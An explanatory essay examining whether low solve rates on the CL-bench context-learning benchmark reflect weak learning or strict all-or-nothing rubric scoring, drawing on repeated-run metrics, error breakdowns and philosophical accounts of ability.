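# Do Low Scores on Context-Learning Benchmarks Show a Real Ability to Learn?

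## What context learning is and how CL-bench tests it

Context learning is a language model's ability to acquire new knowledge from the material that comes with a request and apply it to a task. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent and at Fudan University in Shanghai published CL-bench, a test of this ability, in February 2026. The best of the ten models they tried solved 23.7% of its tasks. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude from that figure that language models have yet to achieve effective context learning but already possess an early form of it.

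A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, calculating at each step which token is likely to come next. Tokens are short words or fragments of words, and a thousand of them make roughly 750 words of English. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, a company feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The weights then store whatever the model has absorbed about subjects such as French grammar or the boiling point of water. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

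The context is everything the model receives with a request, including instructions, documents, examples, and earlier turns of the conversation. If a user pastes in a tax form that the government issued last week, the form becomes part of the context, but the model's weights don't change. The model can use the form in that conversation but not in a new one, unless the user pastes it in again. "Learning" therefore has a restricted meaning in this field. Someone who learned board games this way would have to reread the rulebook before every match, but might still play well.

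### Looking things up, copying a pattern, learning something new

Retrieval, the least demanding use of a context, means finding a stated piece of information and reproducing it. For example, if a long manual gives the tightening torque for a bolt, a question about that torque requires only retrieval. Dou and colleagues argue that existing long-context tests mostly measure retrieval or ordinary reading comprehension.

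In-context learning is an older term that means something narrower than its name suggests. The user shows the model a few worked examples, such as three film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review without a label. The model infers the task from the pattern, though it hardly needs the examples to recognize praise. Dou and colleagues think that such examples mainly convey the format of a task or a shallow rule of thumb.

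In context learning, the context supplies knowledge that the model lacks and needs for the task. Dou and colleagues describe this knowledge as new, while the model already has the reasoning needed to apply it. For example, if the context contains the legal code of an invented country, a model can quote article 12 by retrieval alone. It needs context learning to decide a dispute in which article 12 conflicts with a precedent and the law of any real country would lead to a different verdict.

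In practice, context learning overlaps with retrieval. A model must find article 12 before it can apply it, so every context-learning task involves retrieval, and some of the checks in CL-bench appear to need little else. The sample check in Dou and colleagues' paper requires an answer to give the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as $447 million net or $533 million gross. One of the supplied sources states these figures, so an answer that copied the right line from it would pass the check.

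Their definition also covers instructions about the form of an answer, which they treat as one more type of knowledge that a model has to learn from its context. By that definition, a model that learns a fictional legal code but sets out its verdict under the wrong headings has failed at context learning, though many readers would call it careless instead. A large part of the dispute over what the 23.7% means is about how much of it depends on this definition.

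### What is in the test

CL-bench consists of 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, with an average of about four tasks per context and a maximum of twelve. The contexts include product manuals, research papers, transcripts, code repositories and tables of experimental data. The average input is 10,400 tokens, or about 8,000 words, and the longest is 65,000 tokens. Each input contains all the information a model needs to complete the task. Dou and colleagues chose this design because, when a model has to search for its own material, a wrong answer may come from a bad search and not show what the model can do with a good source.

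The contexts fall into four categories. The table's last column gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had the highest score when CL-bench launched.

| Category | Contexts | Tasks | An example | GPT-5.1 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | 190 | 663 | Judge a case under the laws of a fictional country | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | 140 | 566 | Analyse a position in a game with new mechanics | 23.7% |
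| Procedural task execution | 100 | 471 | Troubleshoot a product from its manual | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 70 | 199 | Find the pattern in measurements of electrons spiralling through a magnetic field | 18.1% |

In the first three categories, the context states the knowledge the model has to apply. In the fourth, the context contains data or a simulated environment, and the model has to work out the rules that govern it.

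A test of learning fails if the model already knew the material, so the experts who wrote CL-bench used three kinds of material to prevent this. They invented some of it, such as a legal system with its own precedents and a programming language with its own syntax. They altered other material, changing the course of a historical event or the definition of a scientific term, so that a model has to set aside what it learned in pretraining as well as learn something new. The rest is real but obscure or very recent, such as a newly released manual or a finding from a narrow professional field. This third kind gives the weakest guarantee, because nobody outside an AI company can be certain what its training data contained, and Dou and colleagues say only that such content is "largely" missing from it. They also found that a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks when the contexts were removed.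 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts in its short guide *CL-bench* that the benchmark measures learning from context rather than recall of memorised facts.

Experts spent about 20 hours writing each context and its tasks, or about 10,000 hours for the whole set. They designed the context first, then the tasks, then the checks. Just over half of the tasks (51.1%) come in sequences over several turns of a conversation, where a later task builds on the solution to an earlier one.

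Tencent has a commercial interest in context learning. Tencent Hunyuan's *Hy3 preview*, which describes one of the company's later models, traces the benchmark to "our own business scenarios" and lists context learning among that model's improvements. This origin may help explain why so many tasks resemble office work, with a procedure to follow and a required format for the result. There is no sign that Tencent's interest biased the launch results. Its own entry, HY 2.0, finished sixth of ten, and Dou and colleagues note that Tencent had released it before the test data were final.

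### How an answer earns a point

For every task, the experts wrote a rubric, a list of yes-or-no requirements for checking an answer. The rubrics contain 31,607 items, an average of 16.6 per task, and one task has 114. The items cover facts, calculations, judgement, procedure, completeness and format. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every item in its rubric. The solve rate is the share of tasks solved, so an answer that meets 16 of 17 items counts the same as one that meets none.

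GPT-5.1 grades the answers. According to Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench family*, the test's download page, it receives only a model's final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Two checks largely rule out the concern that GPT-5.1, which also ranked first, favoured its own answers. Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max repeat the grading, and both agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. Human annotators also reviewed a random sample of 100 answers and found GPT-5.1's verdicts accurate in over 90% of cases.

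In one published example, the context is the technical documentation for SkyNet Logistics, an invented drone-delivery service. It lists the commands that operators may use for navigation, payload handling and safety. The model must turn an operator's plain-English orders into strict pseudocode, a simplified form of program, and give reasons for each choice. Its instructions also require it to refuse unsafe orders and offer a safe alternative that uses only commands from the documentation.

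The operator then asks the model to send drone D-998 to Sector 4 with an urgent load of hazardous material in gusting wind, and to skip the safety checks by calling force_launch_override(). The documentation contains no such command, but it does contain Safety_request_airspace(), which a flight must call to be legal. A correct answer must refuse the override and then write out a legal version of the same delivery.

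Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified the override command as nonexistent and refused to use it. Its alternative plan left out the mandatory airspace request, although its explanation mentioned an error code, ERR-1002, that seems to belong to that step. The plan also did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. Gemini met two of the four rubric items, and the task was marked unsolved.

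Dou and colleagues see this as a fundamental gap in context learning. They write that models can consult documentation for simple purposes, such as spotting a forbidden command, but "struggle to retrieve relevant content from context" when the task is complex. However, one of the two omissions is stronger evidence for this than the other. The airspace request is a local specification, meaning a requirement in the context about an answer's form, procedure or checking that the question often does not repeat. A model that leaves it out has failed to act on a rule of the new system, so a test of learning can fairly count that against it. The drone's number and destination were in the operator's own order, so leaving them out was poor work but not a failure to learn. The refusal did depend on the new documentation, and it was correct, so the same answer could also support the argument that Gemini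 had learned a good part of the SkyNet system.

### The launch results

Dou and colleagues ran each of the ten models, all released in 2025, three times on the full set of tasks. They used modes that let the models reason at length before answering. The average solve rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.1 led with 23.7%, or about 450 of the 1,899 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed with 21.1%, and the other eight scored between 13.2% and 18.1%.

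One of the eight was GPT-5.2, OpenAI's successor to the top-scoring model. It scored 18.1%, which was 5.6 percentage points, or almost a quarter, below its predecessor. Both models' scores varied by less than one point between runs. The drop was larger on tasks with experimental data, from 31.1% to 22.2%. After reading individual answers, Dou and colleagues attribute the decline to GPT-5.2 failing to keep track of cause and effect in long contexts and often breaking constraints that the material stated explicitly. They conclude that skill with long documents and instructions is necessary for context learning but not sufficient. The drop could also reflect a weakness in the test, because a model's score may depend on how it tends to write its answers as well as on how much it can learn.

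CL-bench's classification of failures does not settle whether low scores show a weak ability to learn from context. Among GPT-5.1's unsolved tasks, 55.3% of answers ignored something in the context and 61.5% misused something in it. These figures overlap because one answer can go wrong in several ways. Across the ten models, the share of failures that involved ignoring the context ranged from 55% to 66% and was generally lower for the better performers. The share that involved misuse stayed between 60% and 66% regardless of rank. Stronger models seem to overlook less without being much better at applying what they notice. But 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failures and 40.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's also included a format error, and the table of error types does not separate answers that failed only on format from those that were also wrong in substance.

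Dou and colleagues plot solve rate against input length for five models in their main text, and all five did worse as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5's solve rate fell by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest. Longer contexts may come with harder tasks, so length alone may not explain the decline.

*CL-bench Life* (April 2026), a companion test from the same team, has 405 tasks based on messy everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and workout logs. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of them, and the average was 13.8%.

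### Three ways to read 23.7%

For most of their paper, Dou and colleagues treat the low launch score as a sign that models are weak at context learning. They write that this ability "remains remarkably poor" in the leading models, and they call it a critical bottleneck for practical work. They argue that AI companies have trained models to reason over knowledge from pretraining and have neglected the ability to take in knowledge on the spot.

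Near the end, the CL-bench paper offers a more hopeful interpretation, in which the result is not merely a signal of failure. Some of the tasks require a model to understand an entirely fictional legal system or to extract a law from a mass of data, and the paper argues that solving any of them demonstrates "a nascent capacity for instant learning from context". This nascent-capacity argument requires only that models solve some of these tasks, so it would hold at 5% as well as at 23.7%, provided that the solved tasks really did require learning.

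The two claims are compatible, because an ability can exist and still be weak, but they rest on different evidence. The evidence for the pessimistic claim is the tasks that models failed, assuming they failed because they did not learn. The evidence for the hopeful claim is the tasks that models solved, assuming those tasks could not be solved without learning.

On a rival reading, the first of those assumptions is wrong, and the 23.7% mostly reflects how the test was built. An average task has more than sixteen separate requirements, some of them about format and completeness, and missing any one of them fails the whole task. The model gets one attempt at its final answer. It also has no real harness, meaning software around the model that could keep track of the requirements and check a draft against them. A competent professional working under those conditions might also have a low solve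 rate, but Dou and colleagues report no human score in their main results that would show whether this is so. If the rival reading is right, most failed answers should be nearly correct, and scores should rise when the same model works with a better set-up. If the models are in fact poor at learning from context, their failed answers should miss the substance of the new material, and changing the set-up should do little to help.

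## What solving some hard tasks proves

The nascent-capacity argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A model cannot solve a CL-bench task without learning something new from the context.
- Models solve some CL-bench tasks.
- Therefore, models can learn from context, at least in an early form.

A single success on a hard task is enough to show that a model can learn from context, provided the success is genuine, so the argument doesn't depend on a human score for comparison or a view about what a good score would be. But a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts has shown a less reliable ability than one that succeeds every time.

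### Luck and grading errors

Lucky guessing cannot explain the solved tasks. Suppose a model understood nothing and had an even chance of meeting each rubric item. On a task with 16 items, roughly the average for CL-bench, it would meet all of them about once in 65,536 attempts. It would most likely solve none of the 1,899 tasks, whereas GPT-5.1 solved about 450. Most items are also much harder to guess than a coin toss. One item in *CL-bench Life* requires the correct amount of gold for each of ten players five minutes into a game. Guessing is more likely to succeed when the rubric is short, and some tasks in *CL-bench Life* have only two items.

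Grading errors are a more realistic worry. Human annotators found GPT-5.1's verdicts accurate in over 90% of the answers they checked, so nearly one verdict in ten could be wrong. If every wrong verdict were a false pass, almost 10 points of GPT-5.1's own 23.7% solve rate would be undeserved. More than half of its solved tasks would still count, which is enough for an argument that needs only some successes. But a model near the bottom of the ranking, such as DeepSeek V3.2 with 13.2%, would have few solved tasks left.

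### Whether the solved tasks required learning

The premise that solving a task requires learning is harder to defend. The solve rate fell below 1% without the contexts, so the tasks depend on them. But a task that requires only retrieval also depends on its context. The argument works only if the solved tasks required models to take in a new rule or fact and apply it.

Dou and colleagues support this premise by describing what the tasks demand, but their description applies to the benchmark as a whole. Models solved less than a quarter of the tasks, and those were probably easier than most, just as a student who answers a quarter of the questions in an exam has usually answered the easiest ones.

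The solve rates for different types of task fit this suspicion. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Dou and colleagues compare these texts to structured reference manuals, in which a model has to locate explicit provisions and apply them. Models did much worse on legal advice tasks, which require more judgement because the model must work out who the parties are, weigh the evidence and reason from legal principles. Qwen 3 Max's solve rate was more than 25 percentage points lower on these tasks. Most models also solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems. Models seem to succeed most often when the context states the rule plainly and they mainly have to find it.

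GPT-5.1 did better on tasks with experimental data than on the test as a whole, but this is weaker evidence of learning than it may seem. These tasks supposedly require a model to discover a law for itself. In the published example, about electrons in a magnetic field, the law belongs to classical electrodynamics, which any leading model knows from pretraining, and only the measurements are new. A model that fits a familiar law to new measurements is using its context well, but it hasn't learned the law from that context.

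The nascent-capacity argument is most convincing when the solved tasks use invented or altered material, because a model that relied on its pretraining would have got them wrong. Dou and colleagues do not break down their main results by whether the experts invented, altered or found the material.

A model can also succeed by using a shortcut. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified malignant skin cancers in photographs partly by checking for a ruler, which was less likely to appear in photographs of harmless growths. A legal task would have a similar flaw if the article containing the word "notwithstanding" always decided the case, because a model could find the right article without following the legal code. Long rubrics give some protection, since a single cue is unlikely to produce the verdict, the reasons and the required procedure together.

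### What it takes to have a capability

If some of the solved tasks did require learning, then models have sometimes learned from context. Whether this means they have an ability to do so depends on how "ability" is defined, and definitions differ mainly in how much consistency they require.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, formally defines capability using a model's probability of solving a task in a single attempt. If the probability is below a tiny threshold, ε, the task is practically impossible for the model. If it is at or above a higher threshold, δ, the model can solve the task reliably. The paper counts only reliable solving as a capability, to exclude lucky guesses. The nascent-capacity argument shows that models are above ε on some tasks, but not that they reach δ on any.

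The right value for δ depends on the use. A law firm might want 0.95 or more. If a user can easily recognise a correct answer and throw away the rest, a model with a success rate of 0.1 may still be useful.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar tasks. On this definition, a single failure doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or an unlucky answer. A single success is also inconclusive. The overall score of 23.7% doesn't describe a capability either, since it averages over tasks as different as interpreting regulations and simulating an environment. A claim about a narrower group, such as disputes under invented legal codes, would be easier to test.

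Under the conditional analysis, one of the accounts of ability that philosophers debate, someone is able to do a thing if they would do it if they tried. A cook who is watching television is able to make an omelette because she would make one if she tried. This separates having an ability from using it, which is helpful when judging a model that gets a task right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday.

A language model has no obvious counterpart to trying, so a version of the analysis for models defines trying by behaviour. A model counts as trying to do a task if that aim best explains its output. One way to check is to edit the input and see whether the output changes when the edit matters to the task, and only then. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds when it tries, under some set of conditions that includes the wording of the prompt and the software around the model.

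Suppose article 12 of an invented legal code gives tenants 30 days to appeal, and a model correctly rules that an appeal on day 25 is valid. A researcher can test whether the model used the article by changing 30 to 20, which should reverse the ruling, and separately by changing only the country's name, which should not. A model that passes both checks is very likely applying article 12. If it rules for the tenant in every version, it may simply favour tenants, in which case its original answer was correct by coincidence.

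Under this analysis, an answer that applies the new rules wrongly counts against the ability, but one that makes no use of them is little evidence about whether the model could apply them, because it didn't try. Just over half of GPT-5.1's failed answers on CL-bench ignored something in the context. Since an answer can overlook one condition while following twenty others, the share that made no attempt is probably much smaller. Even with non-attempts set aside, a model's success is weak evidence of a general ability if it tries to apply new rules on only a narrow range of tasks.

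A well-known objection to the conditional analysis concerns people who cannot try. A patient under general anaesthetic would move her hand if she tried, yet few people would say that she is able to move it. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, offers an explanation of why this objection, named after Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm, is so powerful. Similarly, a language model might always overlook a rule deep in a manual that it would apply correctly if it took the rule into account. Anyone who says the model is able to use that rule should be able to point to conditions in which it does.

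Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that seems to float without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may simply be because they have poor control of their hands.

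The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up among people do not learn to speak, but that might be only because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Since he failed even when he did not have to speak, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

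CL-bench requires a model to meet format and completeness requirements in one final answer, and a model may fail those even after learning the substance. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that such additional demands can mask a model's capabilities. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, re-analysed CL-bench, found many near misses, and concluded that the capability exists but "is not reliably exercised during standard generation".

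Someone could use this defence to blame any failure on performance. Firestone's two cases suggest testing such a claim by naming the obstacle, removing it, and seeing whether the result improves, as it did for the babies, or stays poor, as it did for Nim.

### Claiming too little and claiming too much

Researchers can overstate or understate what language models can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that they often understate it, partly in reaction to hype. In one of his examples, a 2017 study found that distracting sentences fooled the best reading-comprehension systems of the time. Later papers cited the study as evidence about current systems, although newer models had halved the error rate by 2019.

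Bowman also discusses tests that researchers build from questions a particular model gets wrong. If a model makes any errors, a researcher with enough patience can build a test on which it scores zero. He concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

It is unclear how far this criticism applies to the two Tencent benchmarks. Dou and colleagues describe experts who designed hard tasks from scratch, which differs from collecting a model's mistakes. *CL-bench Life* says that its annotators aimed for tasks that would challenge the leading models, but it gives only a simplified account of the process because of "policy restrictions". If the annotators adjusted the difficulty until existing models failed, the low scores partly reflect that adjustment. This would weaken the pessimistic reading but barely affect the nascent-capacity argument, because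 solving a task is no less of an achievement when someone chose it for its difficulty.

Bowman considers hype just as real a problem. He cites a prominent 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity, which later studies showed to be a severe overstatement. The nascent-capacity argument risks a similar overstatement with the word "nascent", which suggests an ability that has begun to grow. Solving some tasks at one point in time is evidence that an ability exists, but doesn't show that it is growing. The newer GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.1.

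### Solved once or solved every time

Repeated attempts can show whether a model solves a task occasionally or consistently. Researchers use two measures for this, with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If p is the model's probability of solving a given task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

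pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = the average over all tasks of pᵏ

In the formula for pass@k, (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance of failing all k attempts, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success.

Two imaginary models both have an average solve rate of 20%. Model A has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while Model B always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others. If they get more attempts at each task, only Model A can solve additional tasks.

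| Attempts (k) | Model A, pass@k | Model A, pass^k | Model B, pass@k | Model B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 0.16% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 83% | 0.0003% | 20% | 20% |

With eight attempts, Model A solves 83% of the tasks at least once, because 1 − 0.8⁸ is about 0.83. It almost never solves a task all eight times, because 0.2⁸ is less than three in a million.

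The nascent-capacity argument has a different weakness for each model. Model A can solve any task, including those that demand the most learning, but it is too erratic to rely on. Model B reliably solves a fifth of the tasks, but those may need only retrieval. An average solve rate of 20% could come from either model.

The small variation between runs in the CL-bench results also doesn't show whether a model solves the same tasks each time. GPT-5.1's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three runs. Model A's score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points, even though it solved a largely different set of tasks each time, because its lucky and unlucky answers would mostly cancel out over 1,899 tasks.

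Dou and colleagues noticed more variation in scores for empirical discovery and simulation, and took it as a sign that models are less consistent when they have to find patterns. But that category has only 199 tasks, so chance alone would make its scores vary more than those of a larger category. If a model had an 18% chance of solving each task, its score would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and GPT-5.1's was 3.1.

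Researchers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a model solves a task in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Suppose a model solves a task in three of eight runs. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, three contain two successes and ten contain two failures, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/28, or about 11%, and the estimate of pass@2 is 18/28, or about 64%.

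Real models can fall between A and B. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 tasks that involved completing audit documents for invented companies from folders of financial records. Each model attempted each task eight times, and, as in CL-bench, an answer passed only if it met every applicable rubric item. The best model solved 69% of the tasks in a single attempt but only 44% in all eight. A model like A, with the same 69% chance on every task, would have solved about 5% of them all eight times, while a model like B would have solved 69%.

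A model with a strong average can therefore still be quite inconsistent. Models already know about auditing from pretraining, so these figures measure reliability under strict scoring more than learning from context.

Other tests show similar gaps. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that one model's pass^k, the chance that it solves a task on all k attempts, fell from 81.6% for one attempt to 56.1% for four on simulated retail customer service. If every task had been equally hard for the model, the figure for four attempts would have been about 44%, so the model must have been more dependable on some tasks than on others. The paper uses the term "capability-consistency gap" for the difference between what a model can solve at least once and what it solves consistently.

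The gap can be much wider for weak models. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, one model answered 20.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four runs and 5.2% in all four. Another answered 8.4% correctly at least once and 0.4% in all four, so it was consistently right on only about one in twenty of the questions it ever solved. Some runs used different randomness settings, so these figures are not clean estimates of p.

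### The repeated runs on CL-bench Life

*CL-bench Life* applied both measures to five models, using a random sample of 50 of its 405 tasks to save money. Pass@k rose for every model as attempts increased, but the gains slowed considerably after eight attempts. Pass^k fell sharply for all five, and even the score of GPT-5.4, the best model on the full test, had dropped substantially by the fourth attempt. The researchers infer that extra attempts help only with a limited number of borderline tasks, and that most failures come from tasks that are "intrinsically difficult for current models".

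The fall in pass^k shows that none of the five models resembles Model B, because all of them solve many tasks on some attempts and fail them on others. When a model fails a task it solved earlier with the same context, the material can't be beyond it, and the failure looks more like poor reliability. That inconsistency supports the claim that the ability exists, but it also limits what anyone can build on that ability.

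The slowdown in pass@k is weaker evidence of intrinsic difficulty than it seems, because gains shrink with more attempts even when all tasks are equally hard, as they are for Model A. It gains 63 points between one attempt and eight, but only 14 more between eight and sixteen. The level at which the curve flattens matters more, because it shows roughly what share of the tasks the model can solve given many attempts. If the curve flattened at 40%, the model would never, or almost never, solve more than half of the tasks.

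Fifty tasks are too few to estimate that level precisely. Each task is worth 2 percentage points, and a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. The full test has nine subcategories, so the sample contains five or six tasks from each on average, too few to show which kinds of material are hard.

A small number of attempts also can't distinguish tasks a model is unable to solve from tasks it rarely solves. If a model solves a task once in twenty attempts on average, it will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. The task would then look intrinsically difficult, even though the model can solve it by the standard of the nascent-capacity argument.

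Even when a model never solves a task, the cause may not be an inability to learn. In one published example, a user gives GPT-5.4 four months of bank statements and asks which recurring expense most limits her savings. The model correctly identifies convenience store spending but gets every monthly total wrong, partly because it counts cash withdrawals from the stores' ATMs as purchases. The rubric allows withdrawals to be counted this way, but the totals are still wrong. If the model made the same kind of mistake on every attempt, its pass@k on this task would stay at zero, even though it understood the statements well enough to identify the expense.

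The paper's error analysis makes its inference plausible. Of GPT-5.4's failed answers, 79.7% misused something in the context and only 13.2% had a format error, compared with 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failures on the original CL-bench. So most of the failures probably came from trouble with the material itself, not from formatting the answer. But the 50-task sample doesn't establish the inference, and the result may not carry over to CL-bench, where the contexts are mostly professional documents and invented systems rather than group chats and workout logs.

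### When the argument would go through

The nascent-capacity argument probably succeeds on its weakest reading, in which "models can learn from context" means only that they have sometimes taken in a new rule and applied it correctly. GPT-5.1 very likely did this on some of the 450 or so tasks it solved, since it would be surprising if they all required only copying.

To show that a model has a dependable ability to learn from context, the tasks it solves would have to depend on rules that it didn't already know and couldn't satisfy by quoting a passage. The model would also have to solve the same tasks in most attempts, by a standard that the researchers set in advance, and succeed on other tasks that use the same rules.

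This kind of experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could write a dozen disputes under one invented legal code, give a model eight attempts at each, then change the articles that decide them and test it again. If the model got most of the disputes right at least seven times out of eight, and its verdicts changed to match the revised articles, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the code. If it solved each dispute only once or twice, and its verdicts often didn't change when they should have, the results would show only that it sometimes gets the right answer.

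## How all-or-nothing scoring lowers the solve rate

A model fails a task if it misses a single rubric item, so part of the gap between 23.7% and 100% comes from the scoring rule rather than from a failure to learn.

### The arithmetic of long rubrics

Suppose a rubric has n items and a model has the same probability p of meeting each one, regardless of how it does on the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is p multiplied by itself n times:

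solve rate = pⁿ

The result falls quickly as rubrics get longer.

| Item pass rate (p) | 5 items | 17 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 25% | 0.9% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 59% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 96% | 82% | 50% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 84% | 61% |

CL-bench averages 16.6 items per task, so the middle column is the closest match. By this formula, a model would have to meet about 96% of the items to solve half of the tasks, and 99.4% to solve nine in ten.

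The formula also implies that a modest improvement can look like a breakthrough. A model that goes from meeting 90% of items to meeting 99% would see its solve rate on 17-item tasks rise from 17% to 84%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar point in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about abilities, such as arithmetic with several digits, that seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. The jump appeared when a test gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same models improved smoothly with size. A low score on CL-bench could likewise hide considerable competence, and a sharp rise later could exaggerate the model's progress.

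On CL-bench itself, the formula overstates the effect. Zhong and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on the full benchmark at medium reasoning effort, and it met 76.0% of the rubric items and solved 22.55% of the tasks. The formula predicts a solve rate of about 1%. The unmet items must therefore cluster, with GPT-5.1 missing several on some tasks and none on others.

Differences in rubric length could explain some of this, because a short rubric is easier to complete. But for length alone to produce 22.55%, roughly half the tasks would need rubrics with only three items and the other half rubrics with about 30. Short rubrics don't seem to contain easier items, either. GPT-5.1 met 71.9% of the items on the average task, less than the 76.0% it met when all items were pooled. Long rubrics count for more in the pooled figure, so GPT-5.1 must have done better on their items than on those in short rubrics.

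The more likely explanation is that some tasks are easier than others and that items in the same rubric depend on each other. A model that misreads the date on which an invented law took effect may get the verdict, the penalty and the appeal deadline all wrong, missing three items through one mistake. The number of missed items can therefore overstate how many mistakes the model made.

### How close the failed answers came

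GPT-5.1 failed about 1,470 tasks in Zhong and colleagues' test. It missed exactly one item on 281 of them (19%). If those tasks had counted as solved, its solve rate would have been about 37%.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that most failures are near misses and not "wholesale errors", but their figures support only the second claim. GPT-5.1's failed answers missed about 7,600 requirements in total, or about five each. Without the 281 answers that missed only one, the average is about six. Few people would call an answer that misses six of 17 requirements a near miss.

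*ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the items missed by Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. The model missed at most three items on 48.3% of its failed tasks and at most five on 72.6%. The full counts, which treat missing answers as failures, show how its solve rate would change under a more forgiving rule.

| Unmet items allowed | Tasks Qwen3.5-4B would solve |
|---|---|
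| None | 9.6% |
| Up to 1 | 22.4% |
| Up to 3 | 52.3% |
| Up to 8 | 89.2% |

Allowing one missed item more than doubles this small model's score and brings it level with GPT-5.1's score under strict scoring, although the two studies used different judges. With three missed items allowed, the model passes more than half of the benchmark.

These numbers show how much the scoring rule matters, but they weaken the case for treating near misses as a sign of strong learning. If a small model can get within three items of a perfect score on half of the tasks, that standard can't be very demanding. It is especially lenient on short rubrics. Gemini 3 Pro's plan for the SkyNet drone delivery missed two of four items, so it would pass, even though it left out the airspace request that would have made the flight legal.

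A percentage threshold avoids this problem. *CL-bench Life* counted a task as solved if the answer met a given share of the task's items. When it raised that share from 60% to 100%, GPT-5.4's solve rate fell from about 77% to 19%. The model's answers therefore met at least 60% of the items, but not all of them, on more than half of the tasks, and fell below 60% on only about 23%.

Complete failures are therefore uncommon for the leading models. Whether partial failures count against the models' ability to learn depends on what the missed items tested.

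### What the missed items test

Zhong and colleagues sorted the rubric items into two kinds. A content item depends on which facts or conclusions an answer states. A specification item depends on whether the answer follows a local specification, such as a required format, check or action.

In the paper's example, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of events. A content item might require the model to identify event 4072 as the anomaly. A specification item might require the log to show the flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever a reserved event number is skipped. An answer that labeled the gap "missing_id" instead would fail that item.

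The researchers had GPT-5.1 and a simple rule-based program each classify all 31,592 items in their copy of the benchmark, and kept only the labels on which both agreed. By this method, 55.4% of the items test specifications, 22.6% test content, and 22.0% are ambiguous. Three annotators checked a random sample of 300 items, and their majority verdict matched over 90% of the unambiguous labels. On the 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by one item, 75.3% of the missed items tested specifications.

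GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on content than on specifications, meeting 73.4% of the content items and 76.7% of the specification items. Specifications account for just over half of the items it missed, which is roughly their share of the benchmark. They dominate the misses only in the answers that came closest to passing, so it goes too far to conclude that models learn the material and then slip up on formatting.

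"Specification" is also a broad category, and much of it has little to do with formatting.

| What the item checks | Share of specification items | Met by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation or edge cases | 42.9% | 81.0% |
| Exclusions or forbidden content | 14.7% | 80.1% |
| Order or sequence | 12.6% | 68.4% |
| Required structure | 9.5% | 78.4% |
| Grounding in a source | 6.2% | 79.1% |
| Coverage or completeness | 4.6% | 65.9% |
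| Exact wording | 3.0% | 66.4% |
| Role, tone or style | 1.2% | 59.1% |

The largest group concerns validation and edge cases, such as what to do when an event number is missing. Many of these items are rules of the new system, and a model that doesn't apply them has failed to learn part of it. Items on required structure, exact wording and style are closer to pure presentation. They make up only about 8% of all items in the benchmark, but tasks average 16.6 items, so the average task has more than one presentation item. GPT-5.1 missed about a quarter of them. Because a single missed item fails the whole task under all-or-nothing scoring, even this small category can cause many failures.

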